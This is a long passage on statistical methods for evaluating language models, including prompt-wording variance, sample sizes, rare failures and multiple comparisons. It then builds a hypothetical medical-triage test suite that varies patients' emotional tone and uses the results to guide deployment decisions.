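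A single prompt can be enough when the gap between a model's score and the required standard is large. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether small models could handle routine decisions for an AI agent, such as approving commands. They first tested 16 combinations of model and task, and none met the standard they had set in advance. They then added more models and three paraphrases of each prompt, and still none of the 112 combinations passed.

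Closer contests need several wordings, because adding more questions can't remove the uncertainty from testing only one. In simplified form, the variance of a model's average score is

σ²(wording) / V + σ²(cases) / N

where V is the number of wordings and N the number of cases. Suppose accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of two points. With one wording, the score will have a standard error of at least two points even after a million cases. With ten wordings, this part of the error falls to 0.6 points. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both of them the same cases in the same wordings and analyse the gap between them, because a wording that makes both models worse by the same amount doesn't affect which is better.

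Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications that used LLM judges. In the one that measured safety, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the average effect of wording for less than 0.5%. In Kaplan's own tests, however, the model's random variation contributed more than the judge did. An evaluator can't know in advance where most of the error will come from, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything, followed by a larger test that concentrates its measurements on the biggest source of error.

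### How many cases a test needs

An evaluator comparing two framings should use the same cases for both. The cases that are right under both framings, or wrong under both, provide no information about which framing is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant cases, which are right under one framing and wrong under the other. If b cases went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test statistic is

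(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example with 200 cases, b and c are both 12, so the statistic is zero. If the same 24 changes had split 17 to 7, the statistic would be 4.2, which is barely significant.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compared versions of the test and found that this simple version and the mid-p version detect real differences considerably more often than two stricter versions, the exact conditional test and the one with a continuity correction.

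The number of cases needed depends on the net change in accuracy, δ, and on the share of discordant cases, d. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula that Connor published in 1987. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

| Net drop in accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Discordant cases | Cases needed |
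|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 4% | 10% | about 1,960 |
| 5 points | 8.5% | 3.5% | 12% | about 375 |
| 10 points | 12% | 2% | 14% | about 108 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many cases if the discordant share stays the same. A test with 200 cases can reliably detect a drop of about seven points, so many small studies of tone could not have found an effect of one or two points. *Sticks and Stones* could measure such small effects because it collected thousands of paired answers.

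Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,840 cases per framing if each framing used different cases, compared with 1,960 if both used the same cases.

Repeating each prompt and averaging the results also helps. Wang (2025) calculated the effect in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* for comparisons between models on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. Without pairing or averaging, a difference had to be about 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4. McNemar's test no longer applies when there are several runs per framing, so the evaluator calculates the difference in average score for each case and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √N to get the standard error.

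Repeating the same questions soon brings little further benefit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. Even unlimited runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

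Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour. For example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one it always gets right.

### Rare failures

A test can easily miss a dangerous error that occurs in only one case in a thousand. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three: after n cases with no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

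| Cases with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Humanity's First Exam, several models solved at least one question in each of the 136 families. That is a perfect score on this measure, but the 95% interval still extends down to 97.3%. The rule of three gives a slightly higher lower bound, 97.8%, because it allows for error in only one direction.

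To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% in emergencies with 95% confidence, a health service would need about 3,000 test emergencies without a mistake, all resembling those real users describe. If there are no failures in n tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

### Variants and reruns are not new cases

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, but versions of the same case are not, as the asthma scenario in the ChatGPT Health experiment showed.

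A standard approximation shows how much information is lost. If each case appears in m versions and the results within a case have a correlation of ρ, then n results are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the correlation within a vignette were 0.8, the 960 ChatGPT Health responses, 16 for each vignette, would be worth only about 74 independent ones.

The remedy is to treat the case as the unit of analysis. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and, when estimating the uncertainty, resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how strongly results within a group are correlated. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The reruns in Dobariya and Kumar's first study of rudeness also needed to be grouped by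 case.

Because results from variants of the same case are clustered, extra variants add little evidence about other cases, but they still show which wordings cause problems for that case.

### Testing many framings at once

A test suite might compare 20 framings with the neutral baseline. If none of them has any effect and the comparisons are independent, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level.

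Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which suits an early search for framings to investigate further.

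The correction must cover every comparison the evaluator made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all pairs of models by default, which prevents evaluators from correcting only for the comparisons they report.

But stricter thresholds make real harm easier to miss. At a threshold of 0.05/20, detecting the two-point drop in the earlier table would take about 3,730 cases instead of 1,960. An evaluator can avoid many of these extra cases by naming a few important comparisons in advance, such as fearful versus neutral wording in emergencies, and treating the rest as exploratory.

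The worst framing in an exploratory search will usually look worse than it is, and the best of EmotionPrompt's eleven sentences probably looked better than it was. For the same reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check their best prompt on new questions. Evaluators should also retest the worst framing on new cases and report that result.

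## Building a test suite that varies emotional tone

Suppose a health service runs an assistant that reads patients' messages and advises them how soon they need care. To find out whether tone changes that advice, its team can write a set of cases, word each one in several tones and compare the replies. The suite below has 120 cases, including that of the woman with asthma.

### Choosing the cases

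A random sample of real messages would probably consist mostly of minor problems, where a wrong answer does little harm. The team should therefore include a larger share of borderline and dangerous cases than it receives. A reasonable split is 50 borderline cases, 40 emergencies and 30 cases that clearly need no urgent care. The last group is needed because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would otherwise score well.

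Clinicians should decide which cases are borderline, for example by marking those where they would accept either of two neighbouring urgency levels. If the team instead picks cases where its own model gives inconsistent answers, it will exaggerate that model's sensitivity and make comparisons with other models unfair.

The mix of cases also affects the overall flip rate. Suppose tone changes the answer in 20% of borderline cases and 2% of the others. The flip rate across this suite would be 9.5%. If only one real message in ten is borderline, the rate in use would be 3.8%. The team should report each group's rate separately and, to estimate an overall rate, weight the groups by how often they occur in real messages.

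New cases are safer than published ones, which a model may have seen in training. For the randomised trial of medical chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three physicians revised ten new scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other physicians, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, as real messages do.

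A case should contain what a patient would plausibly know. In the ChatGPT Health experiment, the symptoms-only vignettes were copies of other vignettes with the test results removed and the expected answer unchanged. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that someone with diagnosed type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, so deleting it creates an unlikely patient. When results are removed from a case, clinicians should reassess the expected answer.

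The team then turns each case into a fact sheet. The asthma patient's sheet has five entries: she has asthma, has wheezed for two days, woke twice last night, needs her reliever inhaler every four hours and can speak in full sentences. The clinicians record the acceptable answers before anyone runs a model.

### Choosing the tones

The best source of emotional tones is a few hundred real messages from patients who have agreed to share them. The team notes how patients express feelings and how often. Some will plead, some will complain about waiting, and others will apologise for writing.

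An emotion scheme from psychology can reveal gaps in this list. Zhao and colleagues based their six emotions on Robert Plutchik's theory of basic emotions and James Russell's circumplex model, which arranges feelings by how pleasant they are and how much energy they involve. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in energy, for example, so a suite with only those two would miss patients who sound flat or resigned. But the scheme shouldn't determine which tones to include, because few people ask for urgent medical advice in a happy or disgusted tone, and the six emotions leave out embarrassment, which may lead people to play down their symptoms.

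The example suite uses frightened, angry and apologetic tones. To test intensity, the team can also write a mild and a strong version of the frightened message for some cases. Patients are more likely to show stronger fear by pleading, repeating themselves or writing "please" three times than by changing "afraid" to "extremely afraid", which they rarely do.

A few readers without medical training should then name the emotion in each message and rate its strength, without knowing what the writer intended. If they cannot tell the strong version from the mild one, the test can't show whether intensity matters.

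### Writing the variants

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote vignettes in patients' language, their rule was that the writer could change the wording but not add or remove facts. The six variants below follow the same rule.

| Variant | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | "I have asthma. I've been wheezing for two days and I woke twice last night. I need my reliever inhaler every four hours. I can still speak in full sentences. Do I need emergency care tonight?" |
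| Neutral paraphrase | "I'm asthmatic and I've had a wheeze for two days. Last night I woke up twice. Every four hours I need my reliever inhaler. I can still talk in full sentences. Should I get emergency care tonight?" |
| Irrelevant sentence | "I have asthma. I've been wheezing for two days and I woke twice last night. I need my reliever inhaler every four hours. I can still speak in full sentences. I'm typing this on my laptop because my phone is charging. Do I need emergency care tonight?" |
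| Frightened | "I'm really scared. I have asthma and I've been wheezing for two days, and I woke twice last night. I need my reliever inhaler every four hours. I can still speak in full sentences. Please, do I need emergency care tonight? I'm so frightened" |
| Angry | "This is ridiculous. I have asthma, I've been wheezing for two days and I woke twice last night. I need my reliever inhaler every four hours and I'm fed up with it. Yes, I can still speak in full sentences. Just tell me, do I need emergency care tonight?" |
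| Apologetic | "Sorry to bother you. I have asthma, and I've been wheezing for two days and woke twice last night. I need my reliever inhaler every four hours. I can still speak in full sentences. I feel silly asking, but do I need emergency care tonight?" |

Test writers can easily break the rule by accident. "I'm shaking" conveys fear, but it also reports tremor, which is a symptom and a common side effect of reliever inhalers. "I feel like something terrible is about to happen" is worse, because doctors treat a sense of impending doom as a warning sign in some emergencies. "It's probably nothing" gives the apologetic patient's opinion of her case, so it belongs with the claim-bearing framings even though it suits her tone.

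Many experiments save effort by putting a sentence such as "I am very angry" in front of an unchanged question, but hardly anyone writes like that. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o to express a feeling about the assistant solving the problem, which produced, for example, "I'm absolutely thrilled to tackle this ethical dilemma with you!" A patient's fear, however, is about the illness, and it usually affects more than the opening sentence.

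Small edits can sound just as odd. Gourabathina and colleagues gave GPT-4o "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze" as a sample rewrite for the colourful tone. Their instructions for the uncertain tone asked for "uncertain/anxious" language, which mixes two tones that a doctor might respond to differently.

A baseline prompt can also include emotion by accident. In one rewrite by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a man with diabetes is "worried" that his results mean something serious, whereas in the original message he only asked for help understanding them. This would make the neutral and frightened versions too similar in a test of tone, though it hardly matters in a test of answer format.

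If one model writes every variant, the suite measures how the assistant reacts to that model's idea of a frightened person. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method for generating realistic users and bans habits it calls "GPT-isms", such as summarising the other side's points or saying "I understand". A better approach is for people to write about half the variants and for two or more models to draft the rest. The team should record who or what wrote each one. If fear changes the advice only in the variants from one model, the cause is probably that model's style.

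Frightened people may also make more typing errors, but the team should test spelling separately. If only the frightened messages contain typing errors, an evaluator could easily mistake the effect of the errors for an effect of fear. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in each question. On school arithmetic, the accuracy of one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%. GPT-5.4 lost between 5 and 15 percentage points on average across four benchmarks. Some errors also change the facts, as when "every 4 hours" becomes "every 5 hours".

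### Checking the variants

Clinicians who have not seen any model's answers should compare each rewrite with its fact sheet. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked their reviewer five things:

- Does the message keep every fact and add none?
- Does it make clinical sense?
- Does it convey the same urgency as the original?
- How plausible is it as a patient's own words, from 1 to 5?
- Does it have any major problem?

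The researchers' reviewer gave 53 of the 60 rewrites a 4 or 5 for plausibility. The researchers had to replace eight rewrites, four of which had softened the urgency.

If the model that writes the variants softens the symptoms when it changes the tone, the test can show an effect of tone that isn't real. Suppose the model understates the symptoms in 10% of the apologetic variants and in none of the others. An assistant that correctly gives less urgent advice for the milder symptoms could then appear to change its answer because of the apology in up to 10% of cases.

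At the same rejection rate, about 80 of the 600 rewrites in this suite would fail. The number could be higher, because emotional rewrites are easier to get wrong than plain ones. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on every rewrite, the first round of checking takes 40 hours of their combined time. Running the same messages more often or in another answer format requires no further checking.

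The clinicians can still overlook a change because they know the two texts are supposed to match. For a sample of cases, the team should also ask other clinicians to recommend care after each reads only one version, as Gourabathina and colleagues did.

A language model can help catch missing facts, but its judgment shouldn't be final. In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) rewrote 15 prompts by hand in nine styles and asked GPT-4.1 to score whether each version kept the same meaning. The average scores ranged from 4.3 to 5 out of 5, and the aggressive versions received a 5. But GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and compared the answers, so if it misread a prompt, nothing would have caught the mistake. Sotic and Kamps acknowledge that using one model to produce and judge the answers could bias the results.

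Variants of a program are easier to check than variants of a patient's message, because a program can be run. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote programs in ways meant to preserve their behavior, then ran each program's own tests and discarded any version that gave different results. A medical suite depends on human reviewers instead.

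### Separating tone from other changes

A frightened message adds new wording and extra text to the baseline as well as fear, and the model's answers may also vary by chance. The controls measure how much wording, extra text and chance affect the answers. Each row of the hypothetical results below compares answers with those to the neutral baseline.

| Second message | Flip rate | Possible causes |
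|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline again | 5% | Chance |
| Neutral paraphrase | 8% | Chance, rewording |
| Irrelevant sentence | 6% | Chance, extra text |
| Frightened | 14% | Chance, rewording, extra text, fear |

If these effects simply add up, rewording accounts for 3 percentage points, extra text for 1 and fear for 5. Comparing the frightened message only with the baseline would have suggested an effect of 14 points. The calculation is approximate because the causes can interact, and each emotional variant may reword the message more or less than the paraphrase does.

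Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test shows why a neutral paraphrase is useful. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the problems in six emotional tones but included no neutral paraphrase. All four models scored lowest on the surprised versions, 3 to 4.5 points below the next-worst emotion. Surprise might interfere with arithmetic, or GPT-4o might have lost more details when writing those versions. A neutral paraphrase would have shown how much rewording alone lowered accuracy, and a check of the facts could have identified damaged problems.

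The irrelevant sentence should be about as long as the text that the emotional variants add. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a model's accuracy on 500 arithmetic problems fell from 69.4% to 66.2% with neutral padding. That drop could be chance, but it is about the same size as many reported effects of tone.

The team should repeat the emotional variants as well as the baseline. Mahmud and colleagues repeated their tests of coding agents, AI systems that edit software, on both original and rewritten code. Rewriting the code lowered the agents' success rate by up to 6.7 points, but the drop was statistically significant in only six of 16 combinations of model, software and benchmark. If they had run each version only once, they could have blamed the rewriting for many failures that also occur with the original code.

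### Combining tone with opinions and answer format

The service answers in free text, but the team may also want a version in which the model picks a letter, because letters are easier to score. The lettered options should include "see a doctor today", which the ChatGPT Health scale lacked. With six variants and two formats, running each of the 120 cases five times in each combination of variant and format takes 7,200 runs.

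A factorial design tests combinations of factors, such as tone and answer format, to show whether one changes the effect of another. The next factor to add is a claim, such as "My friends say it is nothing." Adding this claim to all six variants would double the number of runs to 14,400. Adding it only to the neutral and frightened messages would take 2,400 more runs, and every case would then have all eight combinations of two tones, two formats and the presence or absence of the claim.

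These combinations can reveal problems that separate tests would miss. Suppose the assistant under-triages 10% of neutral messages, 12% of frightened ones and 15% of neutral ones that include the friends' opinion. If the two effects added up, it would under-triage 17% of frightened messages that include the opinion. If it actually under-triages 25%, fear makes the model more likely to accept the friends' view. The experiment on warm models suggests this could happen, since those models made especially many errors when a message contained both an emotion and a false belief.

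A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. With three factors, the team could run four of the eight:

| Tone | Friends' opinion | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | Free text |
| Neutral | Yes | Letter |
| Frightened | No | Letter |
| Frightened | Yes | Free text |

This design can't distinguish an effect of tone from an interaction between opinion and format, even though each tone appears once with the opinion and once without it, and once in each format. Suppose fear has no effect and the friends' opinion does harm only in free text. All the harm then appears in the last row, where the message is frightened, so the frightened messages look worse on average.

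Running only half the combinations is safer with more factors. If the team also varied spelling and message length, there would be 32 combinations. If it ran only the 16 in which an even number of factors differ from the baseline, the effect of tone would be confounded only with an interaction among the other four factors, which is usually small. With three factors, it is worth running all eight combinations.

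Each run should start a new conversation, and the messages should be sent in random order. If the team tested all the neutral messages one week and the frightened ones the next, a model update in between could look like an effect of fear.

### Cases where the answer should change

An assistant could pass every test so far by paying little attention to the message. If it told everyone with asthma to see a doctor today, neither fear nor the friends' opinion would change its advice. The suite therefore needs pairs of cases where changing one fact changes the right answer.

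For the asthma patient, the team can replace "I can still speak in full sentences" with "I have to stop for breath in the middle of a sentence". She now needs emergency care, and the model should say so whether she sounds calm or frightened. In other pairs, the edit should make the case less urgent, so that a model can't succeed by recommending more care whenever it detects an edit. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly.

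Some pairs should keep the symptoms the same and change who gives an opinion, for example by replacing the friends with the nurse who examined the patient. Clinicians decide for each case whether the nurse's report is enough to change the right answer.

Creating changed versions of 40 cases, in a neutral and a frightened tone, brings the suite to 10,400 runs:

| Part of the suite | Calculation | Runs |
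|---|---|---|
| Tones and controls | 120 cases × 6 variants × 2 formats × 5 repeats | 7,200 |
| Friends' opinion added | 120 × 2 × 2 × 5 | 2,400 |
| Changed facts | 40 × 2 × 2 × 5 | 800 |
| Total | | 10,400 |

### Keeping the suite private

If the test cases appear online, developers may train later models on them, perhaps without knowing it. A model that has memorised a case could give the right answer in every tone, which would hide its sensitivity to tone on new cases.

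Leaks can also make a model look more sensitive to tone than it is. Suppose a team takes its neutral baselines from a public benchmark and writes its own emotional variants. The model may have seen only the baselines in training, so it does better on them than on any rewrite, and every tone appears harmful. The neutral paraphrase helps detect this, because the model won't have seen that wording either.

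The team can publish its method and a few examples while keeping most of the cases private. If it tests a commercial model, it should check that the provider's terms rule out training on the messages. The team can also spoil its own test by adjusting the system prompt until the suite gives good results, so it should set aside perhaps 40 of the 120 cases until the prompt is final.

### Scripted conversations

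Many consultations take more than one message, so a single-message test will sometimes score a model before it has the information it asked for. In the triage replication, 37% of the free-text replies asked the patient at least one direct question, according to a keyword search, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance. The team would add likely questions to the fact sheet, such as whether the inhaler is helping less than usual, and write an answer to each question in every tone. During the test, a person or program matches the model's question to the closest answer. If no answer fits, the patient replies, "I'm not sure."

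The facts then stay the same in every conversation, which makes the results easy to compare. But the emotion also stays the same, which is less realistic. A frightened patient might calm down after a clear explanation, and an angry one might refuse to answer a fourth question.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that follows written instructions to play a person talking to the assistant under test. It can answer unexpected questions and change its emotional tone during the conversation.

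*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes users who ask for services the assistant can't provide, wander off the subject, lose patience or send half-finished messages. The impatient user becomes angry when the assistant admits failure, or when it has all the information it needs and still hasn't solved the problem. Anger with a cause like this is more realistic than an outburst at the start of every conversation.

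In *AgentWorld* (2026), each simulated user has scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A tester can add other traits, such as patience at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system turns the scores into written instructions. But a low patience score does not guarantee that the simulated user will act impatiently, so someone still has to read the conversations.

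*UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding assistants, separates how clearly users describe a problem from what they believe caused it. Some users give precise details and others only a vague impression, and each group includes users who offer no explanation, a correct one, or a plausible but mistaken one. The researchers designed these user types themselves and used records of real sessions to decide how common each should be. A medical version could compare a patient who reports a two-day wheeze with one who says "my chest feels off", and have some patients in each group add that it must be a cold. This would show whether the assistant struggles more with vague descriptions or with false beliefs.

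Simulated users are often poor substitutes for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they lacked realistic frustration, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The lack of frustration is a serious weakness for a test of tone, which needs to reproduce it.

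The choice of simulator also affects the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an assistant's success rate on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. They also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. Simulation overestimated performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a team can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

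A team can reduce its dependence on one simulator by using several. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks. As a first step towards closing the gap, it combined pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour. The team should also compare the simulated conversations with real ones from its own service.

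### What happened when people used the models

The trial by Bean and colleagues shows how much a test without real users can miss. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of the ten new scenarios. One scenario asked the participant to imagine being a student with a sudden, severe headache.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

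The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly. The table compares the resulting answers with the models' responses in conversations with participants.

| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

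Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The emotional variants in a scripted suite contain every fact by design, so they can't reveal this problem.

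Participants also left out relevant information that the models had given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

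The 60-point gap between the models and their users applies to naming conditions, where a single match counted as correct. For the level of care, which matters more to a triage service, the gap was about 12 points, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. The different advice may therefore have come from this missing fact, or from chance, rather than from how the participants worded their messages.

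The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness. Bean and colleagues note that the trial did not capture the urgency and stress of a person with life-threatening symptoms.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients did better than people on both measures, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of 300 conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult when choosing the level of care, and did not predict this at all for naming conditions.

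### What scripted tests cannot establish

A scripted suite can show whether fear changes the assistant's advice when the facts stay the same, but not whether frightened people leave out more facts, misunderstand the reply or ignore it. For any of these reasons, an assistant could serve frightened patients badly even if its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor.

To study these effects, researchers need people who use the assistant themselves. A trial like that of Bean and colleagues could measure what participants leave out and which advice they follow, but participants would only be acting frightened, since researchers can't ethically make them fear for their lives. Researchers could instead study real conversations, with patients' consent, and compare the advice with what clinicians later found. Frightened patients may be sicker than calm ones, so the comparison would have to account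 for how ill they were.

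## Using the results to decide on deployment

The health service's team will use the error rates for each tone to decide whether to launch the assistant. It should write down its decision rule before seeing any results, because people who have spent months on a product can find reasons to accept almost any score. NAAIMES describes a strict version of this, called preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model.

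### Thresholds tied to the existing process

A target such as "95% accuracy" means little unless the team knows how well patients fare without the model. Hu and Ramachandran based their thresholds on cheap methods that a company could use instead of a language model. In one task, a model decided whether an AI agent could run a computer command without asking a person. To pass, it had to approve at most 16.7% of unsafe commands and at least 92.1% of safe ones.

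Both limits were necessary. The smallest model approved only 1.2% of unsafe commands, but that was because it referred almost every command to a person. It approved only 2.9% of safe ones. The next model up in size approved nearly every command, safe or not. A health assistant needs separate limits on under-triage and over-triage for the same reason.

Hu and Ramachandran also required the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold, so a model could not pass because of a lucky score on a small test. A few models scored above a threshold with one phrasing of the prompt, but their intervals included failing scores, and they scored below the threshold with other phrasings.

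The existing process needs testing on the same cases as the model. For a task that involved finding relevant past messages, Hu and Ramachandran set the threshold at 47.9%, the share that an ordinary keyword search had found in one dataset, but the same search found only 44.0% in the test data. For the health service, the existing process might be the nurses who answer its phone line. They should receive the cases in each tone too, since people's advice can also vary with tone.

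Matching the nurses' average may not be enough if the assistant works alone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing models, argues that an AI agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one. A nurse who reads the assistant's advice before the patient does can catch some of its mistakes.

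### Choosing between two models

Suppose the team tests two models on the same cases in three tones and weights each kind of case by how often it occurs in real messages. The table shows the percentage of messages in each tone that receive too little or too much care.

| Tone | Model A, under-triage | Model A, over-triage | Model B, under-triage | Model B, over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
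| Frightened | 1% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
| Apologetic | 8% | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Model A is more accurate than model B on neutral and frightened messages, and both are 90% accurate on apologetic ones. But A under-triages many more of the patients who apologise for writing than B does. When the wording changes from neutral to apologetic, at least 7% of cases go from adequate advice to too little care with A, compared with at least 1% with B.

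The better choice depends on how many patients write apologetically and how much worse under-triage is than over-triage. The next table gives errors per 10,000 messages, assuming that 20% of the messages have a frightened tone. The last column shows how many times worse an under-triage must be than an over-triage before B becomes the better choice.

| Apologetic share | Under-triage, A | Under-triage, B | Over-triage, A | Over-triage, B | Break-even |
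|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 128 | 104 | 432 | 820 | 16 |
| 10% | 170 | 110 | 420 | 820 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 275 | 125 | 390 | 820 | 2.9 |

In the middle row, choosing B prevents 60 under-triages and causes 400 extra over-triages, so it is worthwhile if one under-triage is at least 6.7 times as bad as one over-triage. If clinicians put the ratio at nine, the team should choose B when 10% or 25% of patients write apologetically, and A when only 4% do. Model A has higher overall accuracy in every row, so a team choosing by accuracy alone would always pick it.

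The team won't know either number precisely. If 30 of 300 sampled messages are apologetic, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 14%. At 7%, the break-even ratio is about nine, so the two models would be almost equally good at the clinicians' ratio. Reading more messages would help more than running the models again.

Giving every under-triage the same penalty is also crude, because sending home a patient with a heart attack is far worse than delaying an appointment about a rash. Clinicians can instead set a penalty for each possible recommendation in each case when they write the fact sheets. They should do this before the test, since the choice of penalties can determine which model scores best.

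### The worst plausible tone

If only 4% of patients write apologetically, the cost calculation can still favour A, even though A would give 8% of those patients too little care, because the other patients avoid so many unnecessary visits. Apologetic patients would then bear most of the added risk while others got most of the benefit. The team can prevent this by setting a maximum under-triage rate for every plausible tone, as well as the limit on the average. NAAIMES similarly suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

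The team has to define "plausible" in advance, or it could dismiss any tone that gives a bad result as unrealistic. One definition would include every tone found in at least one in 200 real messages, plus any rarer tone that clinicians associate with serious illness, such as flat resignation. Elaborate threats against the model would probably not qualify.

Suppose the maximum is 4%. Model A clearly fails. Model B under-triages 2% of apologetic messages, but whether it passes depends on the test's size. With four failures in 200 independent cases, the 95% interval extends up to about 5%, so B fails. With 20 failures in 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 3.1% and B passes. A team with only 200 cases should write more before it rejects the model.

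If neither model passes, the service can keep its nurses, let the assistant draft advice for them to approve, or try to fix the problem. The problem is easier to fix when the failures follow a pattern. The Princeton researchers point out that one model can always fail on the same identifiable tasks while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time. Model A's failures are mostly in apologetic messages, so the team knows where to start.

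### Forms and neutral rewriting

An intake form replaces the patient's free message with fixed questions, such as "Can you speak in full sentences?" This removes most of the tone and collects facts that patients often leave out. More than half of patients left out such facts in the first messages that Bean and colleagues read. But fixed questions cannot cover every symptom, and an apologetic patient may tick "mild" for the same symptom that a frightened one marks "severe". Someone struggling to breathe may also give up on a long form.

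Another option is to have a separate model restate each message in neutral words before the triage model reads it. The closest evidence comes from Dubois and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy by rewriting users' assertions as questions but did not test factual advice.

The rewrite may delete distress that matters, such as a sense of impending doom or the hopelessness in a message about suicide. It can also change the facts or the apparent urgency, as some of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' rewrites did. A live service would have no physician checking each rewrite.

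The service could instead run the triage model on both the original message and the rewrite, then use the more urgent recommendation. This protects patients when the rewrite drops a symptom, but it increases over-triage.

### Voting across paraphrases

The service could also create several paraphrases of each message and use the recommendation the model gives most often. Sadrieh describes an earlier method of this kind, Ask Me Anything, in which combining the answers to several imperfect prompts worked better than using one carefully tuned prompt. Using five paraphrases requires five times as many model runs, plus the work of writing the paraphrases.

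Taking a majority vote across paraphrases helps only when the model is usually right. If it has an 80% chance of answering correctly on each of five independent paraphrases, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Paraphrases of one message also tend to share errors, so the real gain is smaller than this calculation suggests.

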